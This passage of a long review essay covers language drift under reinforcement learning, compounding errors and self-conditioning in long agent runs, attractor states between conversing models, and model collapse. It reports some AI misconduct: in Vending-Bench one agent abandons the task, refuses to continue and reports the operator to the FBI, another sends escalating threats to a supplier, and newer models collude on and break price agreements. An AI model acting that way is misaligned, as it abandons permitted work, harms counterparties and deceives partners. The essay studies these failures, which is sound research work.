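The two positions are partly compatible. nostalgebraist argues that the gibberish was worse than readable reasoning would have been. It could still have been better than nothing, though nostalgebraist suspects it wasn't and did not test this. Jose's removal test does address this, but cutting passages out of a model's reasoning leaves a broken text unlike anything the model normally continues, and this alone could lower accuracy.

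A passage can also affect the answer without explaining it. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as an important part of the process that produces an answer, but not a faithful account of the underlying computation. Zhu and colleagues (2026), whom Sullivan and Koller cite, prompted models to compress text into a form that people couldn't read, but language models could still use it almost as well. Strange wording can therefore carry information, though it is unclear whether it did in o3 or GPT-5.

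### Measuring language drift

Sullivan and Koller call a change toward nonstandard, ungrammatical or unreadable language "language drift". Their mildest example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" (only owners can merge), imitates the style of Anthropic's Claude models. They set aside the endless repetition that comes from exploiting a flawed learned score. They focus on new language that is still internally coherent, so language drift in their sense isn't necessarily degeneration.

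Their mathematical definition is broader. Let P be the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a prompt x, and let π be the model's distribution. The language drift of the model is

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

The order matters here, as it did for the chatbot that always answered "yes". Drift is large when the model rarely writes what people write, and infinite if the model gives zero probability to even one text a person might write, however good its own text is.

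A model that picks 256 tokens at random from a vocabulary of about 128,000 has a drift of at most 256 × ln(128,000), or about 3,000, because it gives every human text of that length a tiny probability. Another model writes the same fluent 256-token paragraph almost every time and otherwise writes like a person. If it departs from the paragraph once in a trillion attempts, its drift is about 28. As the departures become rarer, its drift grows without limit and eventually passes the random model's. Drift can therefore be infinite for a model that has only stopped varying its wording, even though it is finite for one that writes gibberish.

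### What the theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR allows unlimited drift from any starting model. They count any series of models whose average reward never falls as a training run. For each prompt, they pair the reasoning text that people would be least likely to write with the best answer. They then blend the starting model with a model that always produces this pair. As the second model's share grows, the reward rises, the probability of every other text shrinks toward zero, and drift grows without limit.

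The proof does not depend on the chosen text being strange. If it used the text that people would be most likely to write, every other text would still lose its probability and drift would still grow without limit. The proof also goes directly from the starting model to the blend, without gradient descent. The theorem therefore shows that a reward on the answer permits such models, but not that training moves toward them.

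Their theorem for supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, puts a finite limit on drift. It assumes that the model's average loss on the example distribution never rises during training. Giving almost no probability to a text that occurs in that distribution would make the loss very large, so the model has to keep some probability on every such text. The proof also assumes that every possible text has some chance of occurring in the examples.

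That limit can be too high to be useful. If some text is a million times more common in human writing than in the example distribution, the limit in the proof is at least about a million. A model that wrote random tokens would score far below that. Random tokens are ruled out because they would raise the loss on the examples. A real dataset is finite and leaves out nearly all possible texts, and the loss on it doesn't directly keep the probability of those texts from falling. If the examples are gibberish, supervised finetuning will teach gibberish.

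The most worrying theorem is that limiting drift also limits reward. Raising the cap on drift always raises the maximum possible reward. A perfect model always gives the answer most likely to be right, while people sometimes give other answers. It therefore gives zero probability to something people write, which makes its drift infinite. Blending a little of the perfect model into any imperfect one raises the reward, so if the imperfect model was already the best one under the cap, the blend must exceed the cap.

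This can happen without any change in the wording of the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and give one particular wrong answer the other 10%, and a model writes the same reasoning as they do but becomes steadily more accurate.

| Model's chance of the right answer | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

At 100% accuracy, drift is infinite, and all of it comes from no longer making a human mistake. Yet a very high reward can require little drift in this example, since each tenfold reduction in errors adds only about 0.23.

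Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that this still counts as a change of language. On a problem that people usually get wrong, a model that kept their reasoning and changed only the answer would attach a correct answer to a wrong argument. In Sullivan and Koller's view, the words would then no longer mean what they meant to people. But they overlook that people occasionally reason correctly on such problems. A model could write one of those readable, correct arguments every time. Its drift would be high because it avoided common mistakes, and its text would be easier to follow than most people's.

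So the theorem does not show that high reward requires unreadable text. Sullivan and Koller say that the drift required in practice may be small and probably depends on the task, and they have not yet tested the theorem experimentally. Even so, they conclude that developers must accept more and more drift to keep improving their models with RLVR. Their main evidence for such a trade-off is that DeepSeek's language reward modestly reduced its model's performance, which does little to show whether the trade-off gets steeper.

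### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that, among the available solutions, reinforcement learning favours the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The model learns from its own responses, so it mostly shifts probability among things it was already likely to write.

Keeping only the responses with right answers makes odd wording more common to the extent that it helps the model answer correctly. Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, of which 300 are right and 10 are oddly worded. If the odd wording makes no difference, about 3 of those 10 are right, so odd responses make up 1% of the 300 kept, the same share as before. If 9 of the 10 are right instead, along with 297 ordinary ones, their share rises to 2.9%.

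Shenfeld and colleagues prove that selecting the right responses in this way gives the distribution closest to the original among all those that are always right. In the case where odd wording makes no difference, the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. By Sullivan and Koller's measure, however, the same distribution has infinite drift if people ever make mistakes on these questions, even though its mixture of ordinary and odd wording is unchanged.

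They also prove that repeated policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, converges to the closest perfect solution. The proof requires a reward of 0 or 1 and a set of models that includes every blend of its members, a condition that neural networks generally don't meet. It also leaves out the pushes that happen by chance in small groups of responses.

Their experiments provide evidence of this tendency under more realistic conditions. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded only success and used no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning left performance on older tasks almost unchanged, while supervised finetuning to the same level on the new task often damaged it.

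To find out why, the researchers used a small network that had to label handwritten digits as even or odd, with any even digit counting as a correct label for any other. They found that forgetting depended on how far training moved the network from its original behaviour, rather than on the training method. The KL divergence from the original network to the trained one accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about an older task, classifying clothes. In the language models it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. When the researchers chose the supervised labels to keep this divergence as small as possible, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

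This is only indirect evidence against a general drift into nonsense under RLVR, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured lost abilities, not the readability of reasoning. They also don't know whether the pattern holds in the largest models. The tendency to stay close to the starting model doesn't help much when that model almost never gets the answer right, because every good solution may be some distance from it.

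### A test on three small models

Sullivan and Koller base their main hypothesis on that exception, proposing that language drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. When a model can already solve a task some of the time, RLVR mostly makes its existing good behaviour more frequent, which they call behaviour sharpening. Its language should then stay the same. When the model can't solve the task, training has to find a new method, and the language may change along with it.

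They tested this on three models without instruction training, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions, using either RLVR or supervised finetuning, with five random seeds per combination, for a total of 30 runs. They also compared versions from the two methods that had similar accuracy, in case the better-performing models were simply easier to read.

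Since nobody can calculate the distribution of human language, Sullivan and Koller measured readability instead, adapting an approach from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small language models then tried to guess the original model's answer without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched that answer, even when the answer was wrong. The last two rows of the table summarise the results over all the cut-off points. A negative number in those rows means that reasoning from RLVR was harder to follow than reasoning from supervised finetuning.

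| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy before training, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised finetuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Readability difference, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Readability difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

The untrained models often answered the question and then went on to pose new ones, and the automatic check scored only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was right in another 41% of cases, so it could go from 20% to 61% just by learning to stop after that answer. Those 41 points are about two thirds of its total gain. Llama and Gemma had much less to gain this way, and they were the two models whose reasoning became harder to follow than under supervised finetuning.

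The pattern fits the hypothesis, but there were only three models, and Qwen was far more accurate than the others, besides differing in its need for new behaviour. The comparison also favours supervised finetuning, which taught the models to imitate GSM8K's solutions, a style the readers may have seen in their own training. The results compare the two training methods only with each other, so they don't show that RLVR made any model less readable than it was at the start.

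The score also depends on where a calculation appears. If one text states the total two thirds of the way through and another states it in the last line, the readers will do better on the first at the last three cut-off points, even if both texts are equally clear.

In a second test, models read text from other models trained by the same method from the same starting point, but with different random seeds. Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR were worse at interpreting one another's text than those trained by supervised finetuning. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. This would be consistent with random changes in wording, since a useful new code might be expected to appear in several runs. But the supervised models had all imitated the same solutions, which gave them an advantage in this test. Among the Qwen models, those trained with RLVR did better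 than the supervised ones.

The reasoning did affect the answers. When Sullivan and Koller replaced it with reasoning of similar length from another problem, the model's probability of giving its original answer fell in every run, usually by a large amount.

The printed samples are clumsy but readable. In a problem about a $100 dog-grooming bill, Llama called the $100 "the total cost of the dog" but still worked out the discounted price correctly. Gemma wrote "Chicken sausages are 38" twice before reaching the right total. In another problem, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more. Gemma correctly wrote that Amy had 70, then wrote that Lily had 50 + 50 = 100 and added 20 to get the right combined total of 120. When only the final answer is rewarded, that explanation gets the same reward as a correct one.

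## Models that read their own output

Gemma's wrong line about Lily's friends didn't spoil the final total, but it could have, because each mistake a language model writes becomes part of its own input. The same thing happens on a larger scale when a model works as an agent, taking hundreds of actions with software tools, or talks to another model. Eventually, models have written most of the text it reads, and that text may look less and less like its training data. This differs from training new models on generated text, because the model's weights stay fixed.

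### The compounding-error argument

One well-known argument holds that long runs are bound to fail. Suppose every step has the same probability e of a fatal error, whatever happens at the other steps. The probability of completing n steps without one is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each step, is 0.1%, the model succeeds 90% of the time over 100 steps, 37% over 1,000 and less than 0.01% over 10,000. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", referring to models that generate each token from the ones before it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from similar assumptions but concludes, more hopefully, that a seemingly negligible improvement on a single step can make much longer tasks possible. By the same formula, a model can complete about 0.69/e steps half the time, which is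 69 steps when e is 1% and 6,900 when e is 0.01%.

The formula counts one wrong digit the same as a page of gibberish. Even if its premises hold, they imply only that a long enough task will contain a fatal error, not that the output will become nonsense.

Much also depends on the premise that the model never recovers. Suppose that after an error it has a probability r of getting back on track at each step. In the long run, the share of steps it spends off track is

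e / (e + r)

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.1, that is about 1%, however long the task. With r = 0, it is 100%.

### When a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the other premise, that the error rate stays constant, on a task that needed no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, without reasoning first. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. The accuracy of each new addition also fell, even when the researchers ignored errors in the earlier total.

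To find out why accuracy fell over successive turns, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when the history contained only correct answers, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that long inputs are harder by themselves. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame this problem. But adding more wrong answers to the history reduced accuracy further, even in those large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

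Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show this self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. In models that answer directly, removing the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, but asking them to check their work did not eliminate it. Models that read their own output therefore don't always self-condition.

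An error can also persist without causing others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger one record at a time, again without reasoning. Each answer included a count of the records so far. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one count in the model's history to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one correctly to the wrong count, which was still exactly 10 too high about 20 steps later.

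The model had to carry the count forward from its own output. Adding irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, and it rarely recovered. The same text had little or no effect on the sums that the model calculated from each new record.

### Does the failure rate rise during long tasks?

METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task takes a skilled person and how often AI agents complete it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fitted METR's data reasonably well. A constant rate gives each agent a half-life, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks, from which a constant rate predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks. It actually reached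 80% on 15-minute tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the data, which implied that every model's failure rate fell as the task went on, and that the rate for people fell even faster. This would contradict the idea that agents drift further off course the longer they work.

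*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves can't support that conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a failure rate of 1% per minute and the other half 10%. The average rate starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, nearly all the attempts that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, so the average has fallen to about 1.5%, although the rate never changed within any task. The average can fall in the same way even if the rate rises within each task.

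Zhao therefore gave models the same steps inside shorter and longer tasks. Each task was a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result, and the first 24 steps of the 48-step version were identical to the 24-step version. Qwen3-8B, this time with reasoning, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one. For gpt-oss-20b, with tasks of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points. The chance of an error thus depended on the length of the task as well as on the step itself.

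Much of this effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the longer tasks, not from the models' own mistakes. List length explained most of the gap for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a long task as a new task, starting from the correct halfway value, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

The length of task that agents complete half the time was doubling about every seven months when Ord wrote in 2025, and METR (2026) reports that newer models continued the trend through that year. If an agent's failure rate were constant throughout a task, that rate would have to halve every seven months as new agents appeared to produce this growth.

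### A vending business that went wrong

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business. The agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered stock by email and told a second program, standing in for a human worker, to fill the machine. It could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history but could save notes.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also misread the rules and concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. It looked for a support team that did not exist, sent emails headed "URGENT" and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model tried to report this to the FBI. It later refused to continue, writing, "The business is dead, and this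 is now solely a law enforcement matter," as quoted in The Decoder.

These messages are absurd in context, but they are grammatical and follow from the model's mistaken belief that the business had closed. The continuing fee was evidence against that belief, but the model interpreted it as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to nonsense in another run. It wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent increasingly extreme threats, ending with an "ABSOLUTE FINAL ULTIMATE TOTAL QUANTUM NUCLEAR LEGAL INTERVENTION PREPARATION".

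Every model had runs that went off course and rarely recovered, but many other runs went well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when runs broke down and when the history exceeded the model's memory, so lost information was probably not the main cause.

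Later scores are higher but not directly comparable because the test changed. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version runs for a full simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries, and counts only the final cash balance. The test's creators estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between three newer models, in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models' misbehaviour was easy to understand. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

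An average balance doesn't show whether any single run broke down, and an agent can get a weak result without breaking down. *AutoVend* (2026), a test with 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse, reports that four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule-based program for managing stock.

### What a repeated process settles into

A process that feeds its output back into itself often ends up in the same place from many starting points. That place is an attractor. For example, suppose self-conditioning followed this invented rule, where x is the share of wrong answers in a model's recent history:

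next x = 0.01 + 0.5x

If a model has no mistakes in its history, its error rate goes to 1%, then 1.5%, then 1.75%, and approaches 2%. If its history is entirely wrong, the rate falls to 51%, then 26.5%, and also approaches 2%. That is a little worse than the 1% the model would have without feedback.

If the multiplier is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the share of errors grows until every answer is wrong, which takes ten rounds if the model starts with no errors. Both models become more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own, but only the one with the 1.5 multiplier collapses. Finding self-conditioning in a model is therefore not enough to show that its output will degenerate, because that also depends on how strong the feedback is.

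An attractor can also be a cycle. Suppose a program replaces "acquire" with "purchase", "purchase" with "buy", and "buy" with "purchase". If it runs repeatedly on its own output, it ends up alternating between "purchase" and "buy", whichever of the three words it starts with. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found such two-step cycles when language models repeatedly paraphrased a text. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to next-token prediction reinforcing itself. A model in such a cycle stops producing new wordings, but neither of the texts it alternates between has to be nonsense.

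Ko and Geiping cite a study by Tacheny (2026) that extended this work to prompts asking for negation. The texts converged under some wordings of the prompt and kept changing under others.

### Conversations between copies of a model

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor, in which two copies of the model talking freely tended to move toward profuse gratitude and increasingly abstract spiritual language. Ko and Geiping describe the conversations as starting with philosophy and ending in symbols, with an extremely small vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other, and the increases add up over many turns.

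Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the same bliss state in seven newer or smaller models. Two copies of a model exchanged 60 messages, starting with "Hello!". Their instructions set no task and gave them "complete freedom" to pursue any topic. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the state within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

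Models from more than one company therefore reach this state, but models talking to themselves don't always end up in it. One Claude model reached it while another from the same generation didn't. The open-ended instructions may have encouraged it, since they invited the models to follow whatever emerged.

The way the researchers classified the conversations also limits what the results show. A judge, itself Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned each conversation to one of six phases that lead step by step to bliss, so a conversation heading elsewhere would appear to be stuck in an early phase. The researchers also counted the last two phases together as bliss. One consists of spiritual or meditative language, which can still be meaningful, while the other is "symbolic compression", which fits the definition of degeneration much better. The combined count doesn't show how many conversations reached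 symbolic compression.

Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. When both sides were copies of the same model, the debates began in a shared region and moved toward endpoints specific to that model. The same pattern appeared when neither side had an assigned position.

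Ko and Geiping's main measure of separation is less convincing than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They take a score above 1 to mean that the regions are separate, and the models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the formula can't give a score below 1, and two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. Repeated debates with different random seeds are better evidence, because they ended in similar regions.

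The models' styles at these endpoints were also recognisably different. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others did. Grok 4.1 disagreed the most, and Nemotron argued intensely while agreeing with almost everything. These are habits of argument and don't make the debates meaningless. Twenty turns are too few to show that the models had stopped changing.

### What breaks the loop

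Pairing a model with a different one changes where the conversation ends up, but it usually doesn't erase the model's habits and can spread them to its partner. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the two models' final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to a copy of itself. The distance shrank by 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up slightly farther apart. Claude Haiku moved the least toward its partners and drew them toward its own habit of commenting on the conversation.

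A new task seems to interrupt the bliss state, at least briefly. Lopez-Sola and colleagues put finished conversations in the models' context, then gave them survey questions and harmful requests. The models could still answer. With the conversation in context, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek responded safely to more of the harmful requests than without it, and Gemini and DeepSeek did so without refusing harmless requests more often. The conversation also shifted the models' stated beliefs, for example toward moral relativism. The tests used single scripted questions, so they don't show whether the models would have returned to the bliss state if left alone again.

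A human turn might work the same way, but its content probably matters. In Vending-Bench, an automatic message in the user's role told the model to keep going whenever it stopped using its tools. The run in which Claude had declared its business dead did not recover despite these messages. In Serval's ledger, by contrast, a message before each record gave the last correct count, and all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. Serval repeated the reminder at every step, so the result doesn't show that a single correction would be enough.

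Zhao's fresh start from the halfway point and the remedy that worked in Serval's ledger both depend on getting the correct value from outside the model. For a vending business, that value could come from the actual stock count and delivery records, provided the agent checks them before acting on its own notes.

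## Models trained on the output of earlier models

An agent's mistakes usually end with its run, but they can last longer if a developer trains the next model on what it wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when this goes on for many generations, and calls the decline model collapse. Early on, a model loses rare cases. Later, its output looks little like the original data and often has far less variety. Model collapse affects the whole distribution, but reused outputs can also pass on a single verbal habit, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

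Training models on the output of earlier models is the clearest case in which degeneration has been proved inevitable. The basic proofs assume a closed loop, in which each model learns only from its predecessor's output and every dataset is the same size.

### Refitting a bell curve

Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and fits a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the average and variance that make those numbers most probable. They then throw the numbers away, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat.

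The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own average. That average is always at least as close to them as the true centre is, so the estimate is too small by a factor of 99/100 on average. After t generations the expected variance is

0.99ᵗ

or about 0.37 after 100 generations. A few lucky runs pull this figure up. In a typical run, only about 0.13 is left.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance at 1. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in a single run still shrinks to zero, with probability 1. The changes multiply, so a variance that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of its original value. After 100 generations, a typical run has a variance of about 0.36, while rare runs with very large variances keep the average at 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues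 that the result for a single run matters more than the average, since developers train one series of models and can't average over many.

The centre of the curve also drifts. Its expected squared distance from the original centre grows without limit under the corrected estimate, but never exceeds 1 under maximum likelihood because the steps shrink so quickly. In both cases, the process ends by producing the same number over and over. This degeneration is inevitable, but the repeated number is usually one that the original data could have contained.

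### Why rare events vanish first

A simpler model only copies the frequencies in its data. If each generation draws 1,000 samples, an event with a probability of 1% has a 0.004% chance of being missing from the first sample. For an event with a probability of 0.1% the chance is 37%, and for one with a probability of 0.01% it is 90%. Once an event is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so no later model can produce it.

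The frequencies of common events drift too, so those events also disappear in time, until only one outcome is left. The chance that a particular outcome survives equals its original probability. If the original coin lands heads 60% of the time, the models will end up always producing heads in 60% of runs and always producing tails in the rest.

The bell curve also loses its extremes first. When the variance has fallen to 0.37, the share of numbers more than one original standard deviation from the centre has dropped from 32% to 10%, and the share more than three away from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 1.4 million.

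Neural networks don't reproduce the frequencies in their training data exactly. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and that training may not find the best approximation it can represent. Either kind of error can give some probability to an event missing from the data, which could bring a lost event back or introduce one that never existed.

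Total collapse can take a very long time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in the copying model, the expected number of generations before it happens is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. They calculate that with as much text as the internet holds, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But a rare event, one expected to occur once per dataset, has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, however large the dataset is.

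### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on model output using OPT-125m, a small language model, which they first finetuned on Wikipedia articles. They gave the model each 64-token block of the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens. They then trained the next generation on these continuations.

When the researchers kept none of the original text for training, perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28. The model's perplexity was 115 before any finetuning, so the later generations had still learned a good deal about Wikipedia from generated text. When they put a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

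The printed samples look worse than the scores. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model produced a passage on architecture, though it dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The two later samples still use real words and readable phrases, but they have nothing to do with church towers.

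Resampling may not be the only cause. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which often produces repetition by itself. When they added a strong penalty on repetition, perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original experiment. But a penalty that strong also distorts the text, so neither version shows what would have happened with plain sampling.

### Adding instead of replacing

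Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, did use plain sampling, and trained each new model from scratch. Their models had 9 to 125 million parameters and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one series of models, the researchers replaced the previous dataset with the stories each model generated, and in the other they added those stories to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

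Replacement raised the error in every model they tried. By the eighth generation, the largest model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell, and the third generation wrote a coherent story about a crab looking for a shell. Accumulation also gave the later models more data, so the researchers ran a third series with datasets that grew at the same rate but were purely synthetic. The error still rose, but more slowly than with replacement.

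The "real" stories in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They count as real only because the researchers measured every generation against this fixed set.

Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its error rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses. With replacement, the model ended up producing a single face.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of new error, so the total after n generations is n times the first model's error. With accumulation, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data. Its noise shifts the fitted model by 1/n as much, which adds 1/n² to the squared error:

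1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. In the third series, where the dataset is all synthetic but grows, each generation adds 1/n instead, and that sum grows without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
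| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.635 |

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, prove that the same limit holds for a large family of statistical models, including logistic regression. A model trained on the accumulated real and generated data is at least as accurate as one trained on about 61% of the real data alone, no matter how many generations follow. The result applies when datasets are very large, the model has the right mathematical form and its input features don't change. A neural network learns its own features, so the proof covers at most its last layer.

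A developer may not be able to afford to train on all the data accumulated so far. Dey and Donoho simulated this case by training each generation on a random sample of the accumulated data, the same size as the original dataset. The error seemed to level off at a higher value than when training on all the data, but they couldn't tell whether it had stopped rising.

A closed loop can also avoid collapse without any real data if the synthetic datasets grow faster than in direct proportion to the generation number, according to *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025). If they grew with the square of the generation number, for example, the hundredth model would need 10,000 times as much data as the first. The paper calls such growth a prohibitive practical barrier.

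*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) also proves for regression and bell curves that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the data stays in use. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. That is true when models train only on earlier models' output, because a lost event can't return. But a developer who still has the original data can train on it again.

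### When accumulation is not enough

The π²/6 limit assumes that each model's samples fairly represent what it has learned. A low temperature breaks this assumption by making likely outcomes more likely. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time and every model generates data at a temperature of 0.5, the first model produces 69% heads. With replacement, the fourth model produces 99.8% heads. With accumulation, the share of heads in the pool reaches 84% after ten equal batches and keeps rising, because each new batch has a higher share of heads than the pool.

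In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of accumulating loop and cite an earlier proof that, without fresh human data, the model very probably converges to either always producing one outcome or producing every outcome with equal probability. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no such decline when they accumulated stories generated at a temperature of 0.3, but they trained only a few generations of models.

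Adding human data in every round reduces the drift. Marchi and colleagues prove that enough of it keeps the model near a stable distribution, but their guarantee assumes a very large share of human data. To make the error shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of possible outcomes n grows, they let the ratio of human to synthetic data grow faster than n²·⁵. Ignoring constants, that is more than 100,000 human examples for each synthetic one when there are 100 outcomes. This ratio is sufficient, but a much lower one might also work.

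Collapse can spread between models that train on each other's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. Whether a model collapses depends on whether it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model whose arrows can't be traced back to a stable source. In one of their examples, a model that learns partly from a stable source collapses because it also learns from a model that trains only on its own output, which collapses too.

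### Checking synthetic data before using it

Developers can also filter the generated data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a verifier, either a person or a better model, that accepts or rejects each example. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. The digits became sharper and looked comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. When the generator was retrained on unfiltered output, the digits degenerated.

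The extra information comes from the verifier, so its errors matter too. Suppose a model estimates the average height in a town as 165 cm, the true figure is 170, and the verifier tends to keep examples near 172. Filtering pulls the estimate up from 165, improving it until it reaches 170 and then making it worse as it approaches 172. Yi and colleagues prove for linear regression that repeated filtering always brings the model to the centre of the range the verifier accepts. A stricter verifier changes only how fast the model gets there.

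This resembles training against a learned score, because the verifier is a proxy. A slightly biased verifier would leave the model slightly wrong, which is much better than leaving it able to produce only one digit.

### Can one percent of synthetic data cause collapse?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion, that even 1% of synthetic data can be enough. For linear regression with d inputs, n training examples and noise of variance σ², they show that the test error is roughly

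σ²d/n + p²c²

where p is the synthetic share of the data and c² measures how far the synthetic answers are from the real ones. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't. With invented values of σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, the errors are:

| Training examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
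| 100,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 0.010001 |

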